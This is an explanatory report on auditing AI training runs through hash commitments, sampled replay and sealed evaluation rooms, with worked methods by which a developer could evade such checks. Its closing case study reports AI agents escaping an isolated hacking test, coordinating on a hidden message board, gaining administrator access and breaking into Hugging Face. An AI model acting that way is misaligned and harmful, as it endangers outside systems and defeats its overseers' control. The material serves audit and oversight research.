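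Even with a public draw, a developer could enter several versions of its list and show only one whose draw missed the bad records. If 10 of 1,000 records are bad and 100 are opened, entering five lists instead of one raises the developer's chance of escaping detection from 35 to 88 per cent. The servers therefore accept only one list under each agreed name, which consists of the developer's key, a label and a sequence number.

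A developer who sees a bad draw could still claim that a server had failed and start again under a new name. To prevent this, the auditor asks the servers directly whether they hold a list under the old name. If one does, the audit has to use that list or fail. An honest developer can therefore fail because of somebody else's faulty server, but a more lenient rule would give a dishonest developer a second draw.

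The third source is the commitment itself. It needs no auditor or beacon at the time of the draw, but the developer can privately try different roots until the draw misses the false segments. If 1 per cent of the segments are false and the rule selects 300, about one root in twenty misses them all.

Even a large fraud may be feasible. With 10 per cent of the segments false, the developer would need about 5 × 10^13 attempts. At some 25 hashes per attempt, a GPU that computes ten billion hashes a second would finish in about a day and a half. The rule would have to select about 5,500 records instead of 300 to force a developer with 1 per cent false segments to make 2^80 attempts.

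Liu and Sharma use this third source to draw updates for replay, each with a 1 per cent chance. The software calculates each draw only after recording the state before and after the update. The calculation includes a single-use number. The auditor allows one attempt per number and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

They add that, at a 1 per cent replay rate, retrying until a run passes would take about 100 full training runs. But the number depends on how much the developer falsified. A run with one false update would usually pass on the first attempt, one with 300 would need about 20 attempts, and one with 1,000 about 23,000. Protection against false records therefore comes mostly from the limit of one attempt, which depends on the developer being unable to extract the keys from the obfuscated program and calculate draws in private.

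If a regulator or treaty body can take part, a public source with one registered commitment per run is the safest of the three. The self-computed draw suits a research leaderboard better, because an auditor may not be available during training and cheating brings smaller rewards.

### When to follow a tip

Sometimes the auditor has a reason to look at particular records, such as a former employee's report that something happened in the third week or a sudden change in the model's test scores during one segment. Jin and colleagues recommend adapting the sample to the most worrying threats, because the stages of a computation differ from one another in ways that stored files do not.

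Tips are most useful when violations are concentrated in a few segments, which random openings are likely to miss. Suppose a run has one false segment among 10,000, and a tip points to 50 of them. Fifty random openings would find the false segment 0.5 per cent of the time, so opening the suspected segments is better if the tip is more than 0.5 per cent likely to be right. If 1 per cent of all segments were false, 50 random openings would find at least one about 40 per cent of the time, and only a fairly reliable tip would do better.

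Following a tip leaves fewer openings for the rest of the run. If an auditor can make 300 openings and uses 100 of them on a tip, it has 200 left for a random draw. Its chance of catching a violation in 1 per cent of the segments then falls modestly, from 95 to 87 per cent. Using all 300 on the tip would leave the auditor with no evidence about the remaining segments, and a developer might plant a false tip to achieve this. The auditor should therefore reserve a minimum number of random openings that no tip can reduce.

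The auditor can also divide the run into stages and open more segments from the riskiest ones. Suppose five false segments lie in the last 500 of 10,000, where a developer might do its final specialised training. If the auditor spreads 300 openings evenly over the run, it has a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. Assigning 100 of those openings to the last 500 segments raises the chance to 67 per cent. The auditor must still choose segments at random within each stage, and a developer that learns about the weighting will move its violation to another stage.

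Electricity use could point to training that the developer never recorded. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes software that looks for the regular power pattern of synchronised training in a facility that claims only to run finished models. The software needs at least two meter readings a second and scores them in five-minute windows. A day contains 288 windows, so if each independently had a 1 per cent chance of revealing the training, the chance over a day would be 94 per cent. The windows are unlikely to be independent, though, because a method that hides the pattern in one will probably hide it in others. The software also detects some other workloads that resemble training. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to challenge that day's records, but poor evidence of a violation on its own.

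The scheme's rules determine who may issue a targeted challenge and on what grounds. Shavit suggests that auditors run quick, less precise tests on the records and use the results to decide where a full replay is worthwhile.

### Does the risk outweigh the gain?

Cankaya's condition for deterrence, introduced earlier, is

P × L > G

where P is the probability of detection, L the loss from exposure and G the gain from cheating. Karamuk and colleagues use a slightly different condition:

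P ≥ G / (G + R)

Here R is the penalty, and a caught developer also loses the gain. R must be nine times the gain if the chance of detection is 10 per cent, and nineteen times if it is 5 per cent. Cankaya's version requires ten and twenty times the gain. It seems the better fit for AI training, because a caught developer may be able to keep what it made. Shavit notes that anyone can copy a finished model's weights undetectably.

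Suppose cheating is worth $100 million to a developer, and the auditor opens 300 of 10,000 segments at random. Under Cankaya's condition, the penalty would have to exceed these amounts:

| Violation | Chance of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false segments | 95% | $105 million |
| 31 false segments (one afternoon) | 61% | about $160 million |
| 10 false segments | 26% | $380 million |
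| 1 false segment | 3% | $3.3 billion |

A regulator could plausibly impose the first two penalties on a large company, but the last would require something like revoking its licence. Smaller violations often bring smaller gains. Skipping one segment of training, for example, saves almost nothing, so the penalty for it need not be large. But planting a hidden behaviour in one segment may be worth as much as planting it in a hundred, and random openings deter this least.

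Detection also has to lead to punishment. If a developer expects to explain away half the cases in which it is caught, the penalties in the table have to double. The chance of detection rises with repetition. A developer that falsifies one segment in each of twenty such runs has a 46 per cent chance of being caught at least once. Anchuri and colleagues similarly recommend their sampled checks of finished models for settings with repeated queries and penalties for cheating.

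False alarms limit how severe the penalty can be. If a hardware fault makes an honest segment fail its check once in a thousand times, 26 per cent of honest developers would fail at least one of 300 checks, and no one would agree to a ruinous fine on those terms. If the auditor acts only on two or more failures, it wrongly accuses 3.7 per cent of honest developers, but its chance of catching a developer with 1 per cent false segments drops from 95 to about 80 per cent. Cankaya's agreed procedure for telling error from malice is a better option, and it could include repeating the replay on different hardware.

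The developer will also compare falsifying the log with other ways to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a verification scheme catches violations about as often as its weakest part does, because a rational violator chooses the route with the lowest risk. If auditors catch false records 95 per cent of the time but find hidden data centres only 20 per cent of the time, the developer will train in a hidden data centre, and opening more records won't change that. To deter the developer, the penalty would have to exceed five times the gain, unless the cost of building the hidden data centre is enough of a deterrent.

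## How is an opened record checked without exposing it?

Hashing can detect a record that the developer swapped, and replay can detect training that didn't happen as recorded. Only a test of the record's contents can detect a broken rule. All three checks need the record itself, which the developer doesn't want the auditor to see.

For example, a training run of one million steps with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps has 500 segments, and the auditor draws the one from step 274,000 to step 276,000. The first four steps of the check below follow *OVIG*, the design for outsourced training.

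1. Hash. The developer supplies the checkpoints at both ends of the segment, with their salts and Merkle paths. The auditor recomputes the commitments up to the published root.
2. Neighbours. The auditor confirms that the two checkpoints occupy adjacent places in the tree. The checkpoint at step 276,000 is then also the start of the next segment. The auditor also checks both ends of the run, as described earlier.
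3. Batches. The auditor works out from the committed data order and random seed which batches the 2,000 steps used, and checks those batches against the root of the dataset.
4. Replay. The auditor restores the starting checkpoint, repeats the 2,000 steps and compares the outcome with the committed end.
5. Rule. The auditor tests the data, settings or weights against the rule at issue.

A developer that trained on forbidden data and logged it truthfully would pass the first four steps, so the fifth is still needed even after a perfect replay.

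An auditor can check some rules with arithmetic alone, such as a limit on total computation. Checking others takes judgement, such as a ban on training with code for cyberattacks, because a keyword search misses anything a developer has reworded. Cankaya suggests "inspector agents", AI models that read an opened record and return a verdict. He cites a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li had a version of Claude read a machine's power use, memory use and temperature and decide whether it was training a model or running one. That question has a clear right answer, but experts may disagree about what counts as attack code. The data could also contain text written to mislead the inspecting model, an attack known as prompt injection. Cankaya expects such inspectors only to be good enough to make cheating risky, not to be perfect. If the developer still has the records, the auditor can examine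 them again later with better software.

### Why a replay rarely matches exactly

Comparing hashes can confirm the fourth step only if the replay reproduces every bit of the committed checkpoint, but an honest replay usually differs in many bits.

The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of a sum can change the result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example at 32-bit precision. Adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in that order gives 0.2, but adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives a result about 0.000000015 higher.

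Different types of GPU divide each large sum differently among thousands of threads. They also fetch data from memory at different speeds, which can change the order of the additions. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type gave identical results. Runs on different types drifted further apart as training went on, because each step starts from weights that already differ slightly.

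An auditor could avoid rounding differences by replaying the training on the same type of chip with the order of operations fixed. Fixing the order slows the original training, though, and an auditor may not own the same chips or want to rely on them. The other options are to accept a small difference or to record enough about the rounding to remove it.

### Proof-of-Learning and its failures

Jia and colleagues proposed accepting a small difference in a 2021 method called Proof-of-Learning. As Shavit describes it, the auditor checks that the starting weights look random, picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and replays the training between them. It accepts a segment if

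‖W − W′‖₂ < ε

W is the committed checkpoint at the end of the segment and W′ is the replayed one. The left side is the straight-line distance between them when each checkpoint is treated as a point with one coordinate per weight. The tolerance ε depends on the number of steps in the segment and on how much honest replays differ.

Several teams have since produced false training records that passed checks of this kind. Srivastava and colleagues trace the weakness to the errors the check has to allow for. Differences between honest runs build up over a longer segment, so ε has to grow, which lets a dishonest developer hide larger deviations. The check also reduces millions of weights to a single distance, so a harmful change to a few of them may barely affect the result.

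*OVIG* measured how much cheating such a tolerance allows. A simulated dishonest provider tried to change the model's answers in 100 chosen cases without exceeding the allowed distance. The table gives the share of answers it changed.

| Steps between checkpoints | Qwen3-4B (language) | BERT-large (language) | ResNet-152 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
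| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

The test applied a distance limit in the style of Proof-of-Learning and didn't reproduce the whole published system. It still shows a trade-off. Checkpoints at every step would make the check safer, but no developer could store them for a large model.

Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the change either. In a separate test on ResNet-152, the provider changed all ten answers it had targeted, and the model's overall accuracy fell from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent.

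Proof-of-Learning was also designed for a different dispute. It lets a model's owner prove ownership against a thief who has the final weights and the unordered data but never saw the true transcript. A developer under audit knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more computation on a forgery than on the original run. Shavit therefore defines a stricter goal, Proof-of-Training-Transcript, with these requirements:

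- The check accepts a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- The check takes at most J time.
- Nobody can, in less than F time, turn the true transcript into one with substantially different data or settings that passes with probability above 1 − δ₂.

The auditor wants J to be small and F to be larger than any developer would spend. Shavit left the search for a provably secure method to future work.

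### Recording how the numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues remove the tolerance. The developer computes at 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last few digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding usually erases them.

Rounding fails when the two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. If both parties were rounding to whole numbers, and the developer's GPU got 2.4999 while the auditor's got 2.5001, they would end up with 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs "down" for this result, and the auditor also rounds down. If the GPUs get 1.9999 and 2.0001, both results round to 2, but an auditor who copied the developer's "up" would get 3. The developer therefore logs "ignore" for any result close to the rounded value. Each entry is "up", "down" or "ignore", so five entries fit in one byte.

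With these logs, the researchers got identical results for every pairing of the three GPU types. They trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The developer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal, and the auditor's 1.3 to 1.7 times.

GPT-2's logs took up at least 18 MB for a training step that processed 512 tokens, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the logs for one pass over the 30-trillion-token dataset mentioned earlier would fill about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and a larger model would need more for each token. Nearly all of the entries go unused, because the auditor had to correct its rounding only about 20 to 25 times per step, but nobody yet knows how to predict which entries it will need.

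Exact replay also lets two parties find the first step on which they disagree. In this scheme, the auditor repeats the entire run and builds its own Merkle tree from the hashes of its checkpoints. If the two roots differ, the parties

1. compare the two hashes below the root
2. move to the left half of the tree if the left hashes differ, and otherwise to the right half
3. repeat this until they reach a single checkpoint.

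The search finds the first checkpoint that differs, and the one before it matches. For the 500-segment run, this takes nine comparisons. A judge with little computing power can then replay the short stretch between those two checkpoints and see who was wrong. This protects the developer from a false accusation and the auditor from a false record.

An auditor can't afford to repeat a whole frontier training run, but it could rerun one sampled segment and use binary search to find the first step where its results differ from the developer's. If both sides hashed the weights after every step, eleven comparisons would narrow 2,000 steps down to one.

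The developer writes the rounding log, so it could choose entries that favour the result it wants. Srivastava and colleagues expect the developer to gain little from this, because it can only pick among models trained on the agreed data with the agreed settings, and few entries affect the auditor's calculation. They leave a full analysis to future work, along with training spread over many machines, which is how large models are trained. Their auditor also sees everything, including the weights.

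### Comparing gradients in OVIG

*OVIG* keeps a tolerance but applies it to gradients, the error signals described earlier, instead of weights. Training software often limits or scales gradients before applying them, which can make a dishonest change look small in the weights. The check has four stages:

1. Before the job starts, the client or a calibration service runs a short stretch of honest training and replays it on different GPUs. It records how far the gradients differ at each weight.
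2. It sorts the differences and notes their size at fixed percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. It then triples these values to get the permitted boundary. It does this for absolute differences and for differences relative to the gradient's size.
3. In an audit, the checker replays the segment. It then calculates two gradients on the same batch, one from the replayed weights and one from the committed weights.
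4. The segment fails if the differences exceed the boundary at any percentile.

A dishonest change to a few weights may not affect the total distance much, but it will stand out at the top percentiles.

The team tested the method on Qwen3-4B, BERT-large, ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, using ten types of GPU. It detected every instance of four kinds of cheating: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, calculating at lower precision than promised, and altering the inputs. In the harder test with 100 chosen answers, the provider changed none on any of the three models, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. With only 100 attempts per model, the provider's true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

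Before the tripling, the check wrongly rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps. The team also tested tripled boundaries from one job on another. The error rate was usually close to zero, but a boundary set on mathematics problems wrongly rejected 1.1 per cent of honest segments trained on a set of general instructions. If an auditor opened 300 segments from each developer and checked them against that boundary, about 96 per cent of honest developers would fail at least one check. The auditor would have to calibrate the boundary for each job, which for a private model requires access to the developer's weights and data.

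To estimate the added computation and storage, the team modelled a run of one million steps that changed only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. When five checkers each replayed 5 per cent of the segments, total computation rose by 14.3 per cent, not counting calibration. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps took 46 GiB, against 90.6 TiB for saving one at every step. Saving the 1,863 GiB Olmo checkpoint every 2,000 steps would take about 910 TiB.

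| Method | What the auditor compares | Models tested | Honest work wrongly rejected | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning (2021) | Weights, by one overall distance | See the earlier table | Depends on the tolerance | Frequent full checkpoints |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Hashes of the weights | ResNet-50, GPT-2 | None in the tests | 20 to 40% more time for the developer, plus 18 to 96 MB of logs per step |
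| *OVIG* | Gradients, by percentile | Small parts of four models | Up to 1.1% of segments with a boundary from another job | 14.3% more computation at a 5% sample |

The OVIG team calculates that the rounding logs would take up about 1,150 times as much space as OVIG's checkpoints for the same job. But the rounding method gives a yes-or-no answer that a court could check, while OVIG's boundary is an empirical estimate. OVIG's developers claim to catch only cheating that is visible in the gradients, and the method doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer state. It also requires the client to give the checkers access to the task and its data. Neither team has tested its method on a whole training run of a frontier model.

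### Did the developer use the data it declared?

Replaying training takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for tests that need less and check only the data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed one in 2023 that relies on a model's tendency to overfit recent examples. For a while, the model does better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it hasn't seen. An auditor can run a checkpoint on the batches that the developer says came just before it and look for this advantage. If it is missing, the developer may have trained on something else.

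Srivastava and colleagues report that the method resists several known attacks on Proof-of-Learning. They also note that the temporary overfitting may not always occur, and that the method works only for supervised learning, in which the model learns from fixed examples. It therefore can't check reinforcement learning, where a developer could do much of the training that an auditor worries about.

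Evidence that the model saw the declared text also doesn't rule out other influences on the weights. *OVIG* tried a version of the test on Qwen3-4B that looked for memorisation over ten-step segments. The dishonest provider passed while changing 86 of the 100 chosen answers, the same number it changed with no check. This was again a test of the general approach, not a full reproduction of the 2023 method.

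The same comparison included a check of the model's behaviour against six honestly trained copies, under which the provider changed 64 of the 100 answers. These tests can help find a crude lie about the data or decide where to use a compute-intensive replay, but they can't replace the replay.

### A room inside the developer's site

Zero-knowledge proofs would let the developer keep the record closed, but they are still too slow for whole training runs. The practical alternative is to run the check on computers that can't pass on what they read.

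Shavit's trusted cluster is the simplest form. A third party would maintain it, or both sides would jointly oversee it, and it would have no permanent storage. The auditor would supply hashes, the developer would supply the matching records, and the cluster would replay the segment and output "pass" or "fail". Shavit suggests a separate cluster for each type of AI chip to avoid compatibility problems.

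Both sides would have to trust the same machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this kind of infrastructure "a tall order" between rival states. They list mutually trusted data centres among the projects that need to start early, because most verification methods will take years of research.

Cankaya tries to avoid the need for a single machine that everyone trusts. He proposes an evaluation room at the developer's site with at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Each would come from a different supply chain and run different software, so one flaw would be unlikely to affect them all. The room might need only three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

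His worked example is a single request to a finished model. For a training segment, the same procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The auditor sends a challenge into the room through a data diode, a link that carries signals in only one direction. The sending end has a laser and no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser. The developer can watch the link for any signal going the wrong way.
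2. The developer supplies the checkpoints, batches and settings. Optical splitters, which are just fused glass fibres, copy this data to all three clusters.
3. Each cluster checks the hashes, replays the segment and tests the record against the rule.
4. The clusters compare their answers, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
5. The answer leaves through the developer's equipment, which re-sends the optical signal as it does for the network taps and can delay it by a random time. The auditor's cluster checks a copy.

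The three clusters need fast AI chips for the replay, and nobody can fully inspect a chip that complex. Cankaya would pair these chips with a much simpler computer that each party trusts. The simple computer gives the chips the inputs but not the developer's claimed result. The chips can't copy a result they don't have, so they have to do the calculation. The simple computer then compares the two results itself.

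Exact replay matters more here than in an ordinary audit because if each cluster got a slightly different result and checked for a match within a tolerance, they could disagree about a borderline segment and block the answer. Cankaya proposes that the developer log everything that affects rounding, including chip type, software versions, batch size and how it divided the work among chips, so that other hardware could imitate the original order of operations. He has done this with Qwen3-4B, but only for running the finished model, and his program is an unoptimised proof of concept.

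Replaying training in such a small room would also be slow. Suppose an auditor divided Meta's 54-day run on 16,384 chips into 10,000 segments, each of which took the full cluster about eight minutes. If a rack of 72 similar chips worked just as efficiently, it would need about 30 hours to replay one segment and about a year to replay 300. Making the segments a tenth as long would cut the year to about five weeks, but the developer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints.

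The closest precedents are in nuclear arms control. Cankaya cites CIVET and TRIS, two systems that examine radiation from a warhead without revealing its design. CIVET analyses the detector's data on simple, inspectable hardware and gives inspectors only a pass or fail answer. But a warhead check runs one fixed calculation on a small amount of data, while the evaluation room has to handle terabytes and run new programs as the rules change.

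| | Mutually trusted data centre | Cankaya's evaluation room |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records go | To a shared site, or one run by a third party | Nowhere outside the developer's site |
| What each side has to trust | The same machines | Its own cluster, plus simple optical parts that both sides can inspect |
| Number of sites to guard | One or a few | One at each monitored facility |
| Main unsolved problem | Building machines that rivals both trust | Installing and powering rival computers in one sealed room without creating a leak |

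Cankaya hasn't settled how many rooms to build. More rooms would mean more places where a leak could occur, but with fewer, some developers would have to send their records elsewhere. Nobody has built such a room, and it would need even stricter physical security than the monitored servers.

### What a pass or fail reveals

The auditor's cluster reads the developer's weights and data in full, so confidentiality depends on limiting what leaves the room. A single "pass" or "fail" carries at most one bit of information, but an auditor who can choose the questions can combine the answers to learn more. Seven yes-or-no answers would be enough to find a learning rate among 100 possibilities. Both sides therefore need to approve the test program before it runs. In Cankaya's design, the simple trusted computers can check that both parties have signed it. The limit on output also has to cover more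 detailed answers, such as those in *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol Cankaya mentions. In it, a language model reads private files and answers only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error", so each answer can carry two bits.

A failed check reveals more than a passed one, because investigators need to know where to start. Cankaya would release only the hashes of the suspicious data, which identify the segment but don't reveal its contents.

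The auditor could also extract information by programming its own cluster to give a wrong answer whenever a particular bit in the developer's records is 1. The three clusters would then disagree, no answer would leave the room, and the auditor could infer the bit from the missing answer. To an observer, this looks like an ordinary hardware fault. At one bit per fault, copying the weights of a large model would take trillions of faults, but a short secret such as a setting or a password would take far fewer. Cankaya warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter. He proposes that the two sides agree on a fault rate above which faults count as suspicious, but leaves open what that rate should be.

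Some information gets out before anyone uses the room. The number of published checkpoints can suggest the length of the run. Shavit adds that the developer may have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints, so that the auditor can choose which segments to replay. A competitor could use those distances to see when the developer changed its training method.

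## Who can demand an opening, and what happens on refusal or failure?

The right to demand an opening has to come from a law, treaty or contract that also sets the penalty for refusing, because a published hash doesn't oblige a developer to open anything. The EU's AI Act and the main US state laws on advanced AI give authorities some access to developers' information, but none of them requires hash commitments. Outside researchers who examined OpenAI's internal records after an AI-run cyberattack in July 2026 did so under a voluntary agreement.

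### Reasons to issue a challenge

The table suggests who could decide in each case, and on what evidence.

| Trigger | Who decides | Standard | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine random draw | A public source of randomness | No suspicion needed | The auditor demands more draws than the rules allow |
| Statistical anomaly | The auditor, using a threshold set in advance | A result that honest runs rarely produce | The auditor runs test after test until one raises an alarm |
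| Incident | A regulator, using a severity scale | Serious harm or loss of control, even if nobody broke a rule | The developer plays down the incident, or the auditor opens unrelated records |
| Whistleblower report | An office separate from the auditor | A specific, plausible claim about a run or a date | A rival plants a false report |
| Court order | A judge | Relevance to the case, in proportion to what is at stake | A competitor sues to see trade secrets |
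| Request from another state | A treaty body | A stated concern about a particular rule | The requesting state uses the challenge to spy |

A random draw is the hardest trigger to misuse as a way to search for secrets, because nobody chooses the records. Challenges triggered by anomalies are easier to abuse. If an auditor runs twenty independent tests on every training run, and each test wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest runs, about 64 per cent of honest runs will set off at least one challenge. The rules should therefore fix the number of tests as well as the threshold for flagging a run.

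A whistleblower can sometimes prove a claim without the developer's help. If an employee leaks a record along with its salt and the sibling hashes up to the root, anyone can check that the developer committed to that record. Without the salt and hashes, the leak might be a forgery, and the auditor would have to issue a challenge to find out.

In every case, the auditor should state the question it wants answered and open only the records needed to answer it. A suspicion that a developer trained on attack code in the third week justifies a search of that week's batches, but not of the learning rate for the whole run. This limit can hinder a good investigation, since one record often leads to another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, would let auditors adjust their scope as issues emerge. One compromise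 would let the auditor widen a challenge only after showing whoever approved it what the last opening revealed.

The auditor may also have secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes, for example, that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge. He describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected the code together and then ran it on data that each kept private. The developer in a challenge could likewise approve the test program without seeing the auditor's test data. But an auditor could use that data to seek unrelated information, such as whether the training set contains a particular company's documents, so the rules would still have to limit the number of answers the auditor receives.

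### Powers under existing law

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Under Article 91, it can request the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, specify the information and set a deadline, but the Commission doesn't need to suspect a violation. If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model and appoint independent experts. The evaluation can involve access through the model's ordinary interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can also use this power to investigate risks, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

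The required documentation describes the training method, the data and the amount of computation, but it doesn't have to include a log of the training run. The Commission could probably obtain sealed logs that a developer already keeps by using its power to request other information, but that power is too new for courts to have settled the question.

Article 101 sets fines for developers that refuse a request, give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or deny access for an evaluation. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In the earlier example, where cheating was worth $100 million, a fine of that size would be enough to deter a developer from falsifying ten segments, which needed a penalty of $380 million, but not from falsifying one, which needed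 $3.3 billion.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects certain employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Reports made under these laws could prompt an auditor to demand an opening, but the laws don't set up routine audits of training records. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

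Developers don't need to wait for a new law to commit to their logs. They could send the roots to the regulator during training.

### Levels of audit access

Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor must take on trust. Auditors at the lower levels rely more on information from the company and mostly examine a particular system. At the higher levels, they examine the whole organisation, including how it allocates computing power, how it makes safety decisions and what its staff say in interviews. At the highest level, AAL-4, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

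According to Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 is the highest level current practice reaches. They recommend it for all developers of advanced AI and would like the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Sealed logs would help with these upper levels, although a hash can't show that a record was true when the company wrote it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

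In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models ran as agents, which pursue a task on their own over many steps. Some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found and what access they had in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

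The records were transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, plus messages that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board. These aren't training logs, but an investigator has the same problem with both, namely how to know that the developer has handed over the right records, complete and unaltered. The three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, over three visits:

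| Visit | Transcripts | Messages | How much of the activity the transcripts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The same 1.2 million | Roughly 30 per cent |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The same 1.2 million | A bit over 90 per cent |

OpenAI had picked the first sets by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, got the figure of roughly 30 per cent and invited the team back. For the third visit, it gave them every transcript from the two main models that mentioned the message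 board. This time the team traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set.

OpenAI set the terms:

- The investigation covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts did come from those days.
- The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted.
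- They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. It limited quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, whereas the private version had over a hundred.
- They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

Wijk and colleagues thought OpenAI had been very forthcoming, and stated on the front page that it had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted keeping in mind, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

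A comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted companies to grant the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the US. If companies won't, the commenter said, lawmakers should consider requiring it for incidents above a set severity.

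### What hashes would have added

If OpenAI had committed to a numbered list of all its test transcripts as the agents produced them, the investigators would have known from the first day how many existed. They could have drawn their own random sample from the full list, including transcripts that OpenAI's searches had missed, instead of spending two visits learning that most of the evidence was elsewhere.

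Regular cosigned roots would also have provided dates. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the team had to estimate them from moments when an agent checked the clock. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation, and the team couldn't entirely rule out changes before then. If an outside server had received hashes of the messages as they appeared, the team could have checked for changes.

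The redactions would also have been easier to accept. Some of the published quotations paraphrase reasoning that OpenAI didn't want to release word for word. If each paraphrase had come with the position of the original passage in a committed transcript, a court or regulator could later compare the two.

Hashes wouldn't have recovered missing records, though. The investigators estimate that records of 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity disappeared when their test environments reset. Commitments made outside those environments would only have shown where the gaps were.

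Hashes also wouldn't have widened the scope, which left out how the behaviour arose in training. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs had been leaving each other notes since May, and the main model in the attack was trained while this was possible. The logs of those runs would be important evidence. With a commitment from May, an auditor who had the right to demand the logs could check that OpenAI hadn't edited them since.

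The best confirmation of OpenAI's version of events came from Hugging Face's records. On 20 July, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an online account. While investigating the break-in, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and independently found the same account and the address of an OpenAI server. Because OpenAI didn't control Hugging Face's records, they are evidence that its version is true, which a hash of OpenAI's own logs couldn't have provided.

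### Who decides that something is an incident?

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using an internal server as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, they found that someone had gained administrator access to the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

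If any unauthorised administrator access by an AI agent had counted as an incident, an auditor would have had the right to challenge the records on 5 July, six days before the agents ran those commands. The auditor might also have missed the danger, but could have decided to look without relying on the company's own staff.

METR has proposed a weaker arrangement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers or at least with their review. Outsiders could draw on the resulting list, but companies would still decide what went on it. Sealing the incident log as well as the training log would at least prevent companies from quietly removing entries.

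### Lessons from arms control

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, includes the closest thing to an incident trigger between states. Under Article IX, any member state can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the territory of another member, which has no right to refuse. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

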